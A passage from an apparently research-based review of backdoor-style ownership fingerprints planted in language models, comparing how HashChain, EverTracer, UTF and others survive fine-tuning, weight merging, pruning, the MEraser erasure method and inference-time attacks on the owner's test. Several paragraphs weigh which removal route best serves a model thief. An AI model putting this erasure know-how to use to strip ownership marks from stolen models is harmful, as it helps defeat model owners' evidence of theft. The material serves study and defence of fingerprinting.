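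HashChain lost every reply in all twelve tests, although 70% of its replies survived Taylor pruning of LLaMA-2. Fine-tuning deletes nothing from the model, and a thief may want to do it anyway to adapt the model to his customers.

EverTracer's mark kept an FSR of at least 72% on Falcon and LLaMA-2. On Mistral it fell to 18% and 15% after fine-tuning on Alpaca, and the AG News version never exceeded 38% on LLaMA-3. Xu and colleagues trained the Mistral marks for half as many epochs as the others, which might explain the Mistral results but not the LLaMA-3 ones. The AUC in these weak cases was between 0.73 and 0.90, so the owner's texts still generally scored higher than unseen ones.

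The result also depends on the owner's reference model. On LLaMA-2, when Xu and colleagues did not subtract the reference model's score, the FSR after fine-tuning was 12% to 16% instead of 76% to 79%.

Fine-tuning harmed the AG News mark on LLaMA-2 no more than Taylor pruning did (72%), and far less than random pruning did (27%). Pruning is therefore a more promising way than fine-tuning for a thief to remove this mark, provided he doesn't use the Taylor criterion.

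### Conflicting results for HashChain

Other tests partly confirm that fine-tuning removes HashChain. *KinGuard* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports an FSR of 0% on LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 and at most 10% on Qwen2.5. It shares its first author with EverTracer, and the two papers give identical LLaMA-2 figures for the older fingerprints, so those figures probably come from the same runs. *DNF* (2026) also reports 0% for HashChain, but Instructional Fingerprinting kept all its replies in its tests.

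Fu, Peng and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned marked versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on a variant of Alpaca, and every HashChain and Instructional Fingerprinting reply survived. They had planted the marks by full fine-tuning, whereas EverTracer's tests used LoRA. The fragile and durable marks in the WizardMath pruning tests differed in the same way.

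Fine-tuning often teaches a model to expect a new layout around each question, so an owner who keeps using the old layout may miss a fingerprint that is still there. Russinovich and colleagues let the owner adjust the layout without knowing exactly which one the thief had used. After Alpaca fine-tuning of Llama-3-8B, the owner needed only two trials to find HashChain. They also found that random questions survived fine-tuning better than natural ones. An FSR of 0% may therefore overstate how thoroughly fine-tuning removes the fingerprint.

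### Merging with another model

Merging combines the weights of two models that share an architecture, usually to give the result the skills of both. Xu and colleagues merged the marked Mistral with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a clean model, by task arithmetic, which adds up each model's weight differences from a common base. The table gives the FSR in percent at different shares of the marked model, with EverTracer's AUC in brackets.

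| Share of the marked model | HashChain | Instructional Fingerprinting | ProFLingo | EverTracer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 100 | 88 | 100 (1.00) |
| 70% | 70 | 100 | 77 | 93 (1.00) |
| 50% | 0 | 87.5 | 54 | 87 (0.98) |
| 30% | 0 | 0 | 54 | 66 (0.93) |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 65 | 26 (0.73) |

Merging the marked model in equal parts with another removed HashChain completely and hardly affected EverTracer. EverTracer is weak when the marked model makes up only 10% of the mixture, but a thief who merges at that ratio keeps little of the stolen model. Under TIES, another merging method, EverTracer never fell below 96%, while HashChain was already down to 10% when the marked model made up 90% of the mixture.

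ProFLingo's results are weak evidence about merging. Its prompts exploit quirks of the original Mistral, and the clean partner, Mistral-7B-Instruct, is a fine-tuned version of that model, so it probably gives many of the wrong answers itself. That would explain why the FSR was higher at a 10% share than at 50%.

The pattern reversed on LLaMA-2. In *MEraser*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) merged fingerprinted LLaMA-2 models with WizardMath-7B in equal proportions. HashChain kept 80% of its fingerprint replies, while Instructional Fingerprinting and UTF lost all of theirs. However, *KinGuard* reports that HashChain quickly disappeared when the same two models were merged. Fu and colleagues merged fingerprinted Mistral and Qwen models with clean ones at three ratios, and 15 of the 18 combinations kept every fingerprint reply.

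Because these results conflict, a thief who can't run the owner's test can't be sure that merging will remove the fingerprint. A fingerprint that survives merging may still not survive fine-tuning. *ForgetMark* (2026) introduces a fingerprint that consists of things the owner trained the model to forget. It survived merging at a wide range of ratios, but continued fine-tuning gradually brought back the forgotten answers and weakened the fingerprint.

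### Erasure designed for the purpose

MEraser removes planted fingerprints without knowing the triggers or replies. Zhang and colleagues tested it on three marks in each of three models, LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B and AmberChat-7B, and the FSR was 0% in all nine cases. Fu and colleagues, a different research group, later found that it suppressed 90% to 100% of the fingerprint replies in their own marked models. They add that it needs different settings for each kind of mark, which makes it harder to use for a thief who doesn't know which kind he is trying to remove.

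The next table compares MEraser with fine-tuning and pruning on LLaMA-2-7B. Each cell gives the FSR in percent, with perplexity in brackets. The pruning ratios are the group's usual 5% for L1 and L2 and 20% for Taylor and random.

| Treatment | Instructional Fingerprinting | UTF | HashChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 (4.80) | 100 (9.31) | 100 (6.71) |
| L1 pruning | 87.5 (8.43) | 3 (12.37) | 30 (12.67) |
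| L2 pruning | 100 (7.65) | 81 (11.46) | 40 (12.25) |
| Random pruning | 50 (5.84) | 0 (9.04) | 30 (9.06) |
| Taylor pruning | 100 (5.60) | 3 (8.56) | 70 (8.17) |
| Fine-tuning on ShareGPT | 100 (3.85) | 3 (3.85) | 0 (4.13) |
| MEraser | 0 (7.31) | 0 (4.48) | 0 (4.65) |

Fine-tuning removed the HashChain mark more effectively than any form of pruning and left the model with lower perplexity. Pruning worked against UTF except under L2, but fine-tuning did almost as well, again without raising perplexity. Only MEraser removed Instructional Fingerprinting, which Zhang and colleagues tested on a model that the fingerprint's inventors had marked by full fine-tuning and released. Of the three marks, only Instructional Fingerprinting raised perplexity when removed, by about half on LLaMA-2 and by more on the other two models.

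The HashChain figures after pruning are the same as those in the EverTracer paper, which shares several authors with this one, so they are unlikely to come from a separate experiment. The UTF figures conflict with the group's own tests on WizardMath, where the fingerprint kept at least 90% of its replies after Taylor pruning. The two UTF results suggest that the fingerprint's survival depends on the model or on how the owner planted it.

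The paper's appendix describes random pruning as dropping each parameter with probability 0.5, which leaves the heads and neurons in place. If that is right, the random pruning row can't be compared with the random results in earlier sections, which come from deleting groups. But zeroing half of a model's weights at random should ruin it, and perplexity rose only from 4.80 to 5.84 for the model with Instructional Fingerprinting. According to the main text, the pruning ratio is 20% and all four methods come from LLM-Pruner, whose random option deletes whole groups. The appendix may therefore describe the wrong operation.

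Judged by perplexity, MEraser does little harm to the models, and perplexity even improved when it removed UTF and HashChain. Zhang and colleagues suggest that planting these fingerprints had overfitted the models and that the erasure undid some of the damage. Their accuracy results are less favourable. They tested Mistral-7B on the three rounds of ANLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Guessing would score about 33%. Average accuracy fell from 45.4% to 40.5% after MEraser removed UTF and from 44.9% to 41.8% after it removed HashChain, so the models lost about 40% and 27% of their lead over guessing. On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell by 4.4 points for UTF and 0.6 for HashChain.

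### Interfering with the owner's test

Nasery and colleagues designed attacks around the weaknesses of particular fingerprinting methods. The attacks run while the model is in service and leave its weights unchanged. They tested ten fingerprints that an owner can check through an online service, on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters. For eight of the ten, including HashChain, Instructional Fingerprinting, ProFLingo and MERGEPRINT, the attacks stopped all of the owner's queries from identifying the model. They stopped 94% of queries for EditMF, which hides invented facts in the model, and 65% for a statistical watermark that appears only in answers on a chosen subject.

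Nasery and colleagues measured the loss in performance on four benchmarks, which cover instruction-following, school maths, expert science questions and factual recall. The loss was close to zero for the optimised prompts of ProFLingo and similar methods. For planted replies, it was typically around 5% of the original score and at most about 10%. Taylor pruning can lower scores far more. Salim and colleagues found that a 10% cut guided by text from books lowered a Llama model's score on GSM8K, one of the same benchmarks, by about three quarters.

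The success rates depend on how strictly the owner checks the replies. If the owner accepts the expected word anywhere in the answer, about 95% of HashChain's 128 test queries fail instead of all of them, so about six still work. An unrelated model would match six or more by accident only about twice in a thousand cases, even if the looser check made accidental matches ten times as common as Russinovich and colleagues estimate. The owner might therefore still have a good claim.

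The same is true of the watermark. About 35% of the answers still carried a signal that would appear in fewer than 1% of unmarked answers, and an owner can ask many questions to look for it. Nasery and colleagues consider this design more secure than memorised replies.

Their results cover only chatbots, not models that use tools or reason at length. They also left out EverTracer because its test needs token probabilities. Xu and colleagues say nobody has systematically studied attacks that erase memorised text to evade a fingerprint, and that they don't know whether EverTracer would survive MEraser. The good results for EverTracer therefore come from attacks that were not designed to defeat it.

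### The case for testing pruning all the same

A thief who cares only about defeating the fingerprint would often do better to fine-tune the model or interfere with the test. But pruning also makes the model cheaper to run, which the other routes do not. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) note in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* that people who run models prune them, or store the weights at lower precision, to cut costs. They found that these changes often disable fingerprints made of fixed questions and replies.

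Someone who uses an open model in breach of its licence may not know that it has a fingerprint, so EverTracer's argument for Taylor pruning applies well to them. If the fingerprint disappears, the owner loses the evidence even though nobody attacked it.

Such a user would probably also tune the model after pruning it. LLM-Pruner's recovery tuning uses LoRA and Alpaca, and is nearly the same as the fine-tuning that reduced HashChain to 0% in the EverTracer tests. The 70% that remained after Taylor pruning may therefore not survive both steps, though none of these papers tested them together on HashChain. Testing pruning and fine-tuning separately could overstate how well a fingerprint survives.

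*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) follows a more realistic sequence. It compares LLaMA-2-7B with a pruned version, then with that version after further pretraining, and finally after fine-tuning on conversations. The test covers fingerprints that an owner reads from inside the model, so it doesn't settle the question for planted replies.

Recent black-box fingerprints are routinely tested against pruning, among many other checks. In *The Shape of Ownership*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a model to write its conclusions on a chosen subject, such as medical diagnosis, in private sentence structures. The owner asks 100 ordinary questions and claims the model if more than 22 answers have one of those structures. The test identified the marked model in all 57 combinations of model and condition. The conditions included pruning, fine-tuning and training a new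 model on the marked model's answers.

Gloaguen and colleagues spread a statistical signal over everything the model writes in French and pool up to 1,000 answers to detect it. They detected the signal in all 25 deployment settings they tested, and the models' average benchmark accuracy changed by at most one point. However, the pruning in those settings sets individual weights to zero, so the signal might not survive structured pruning, which does more damage.
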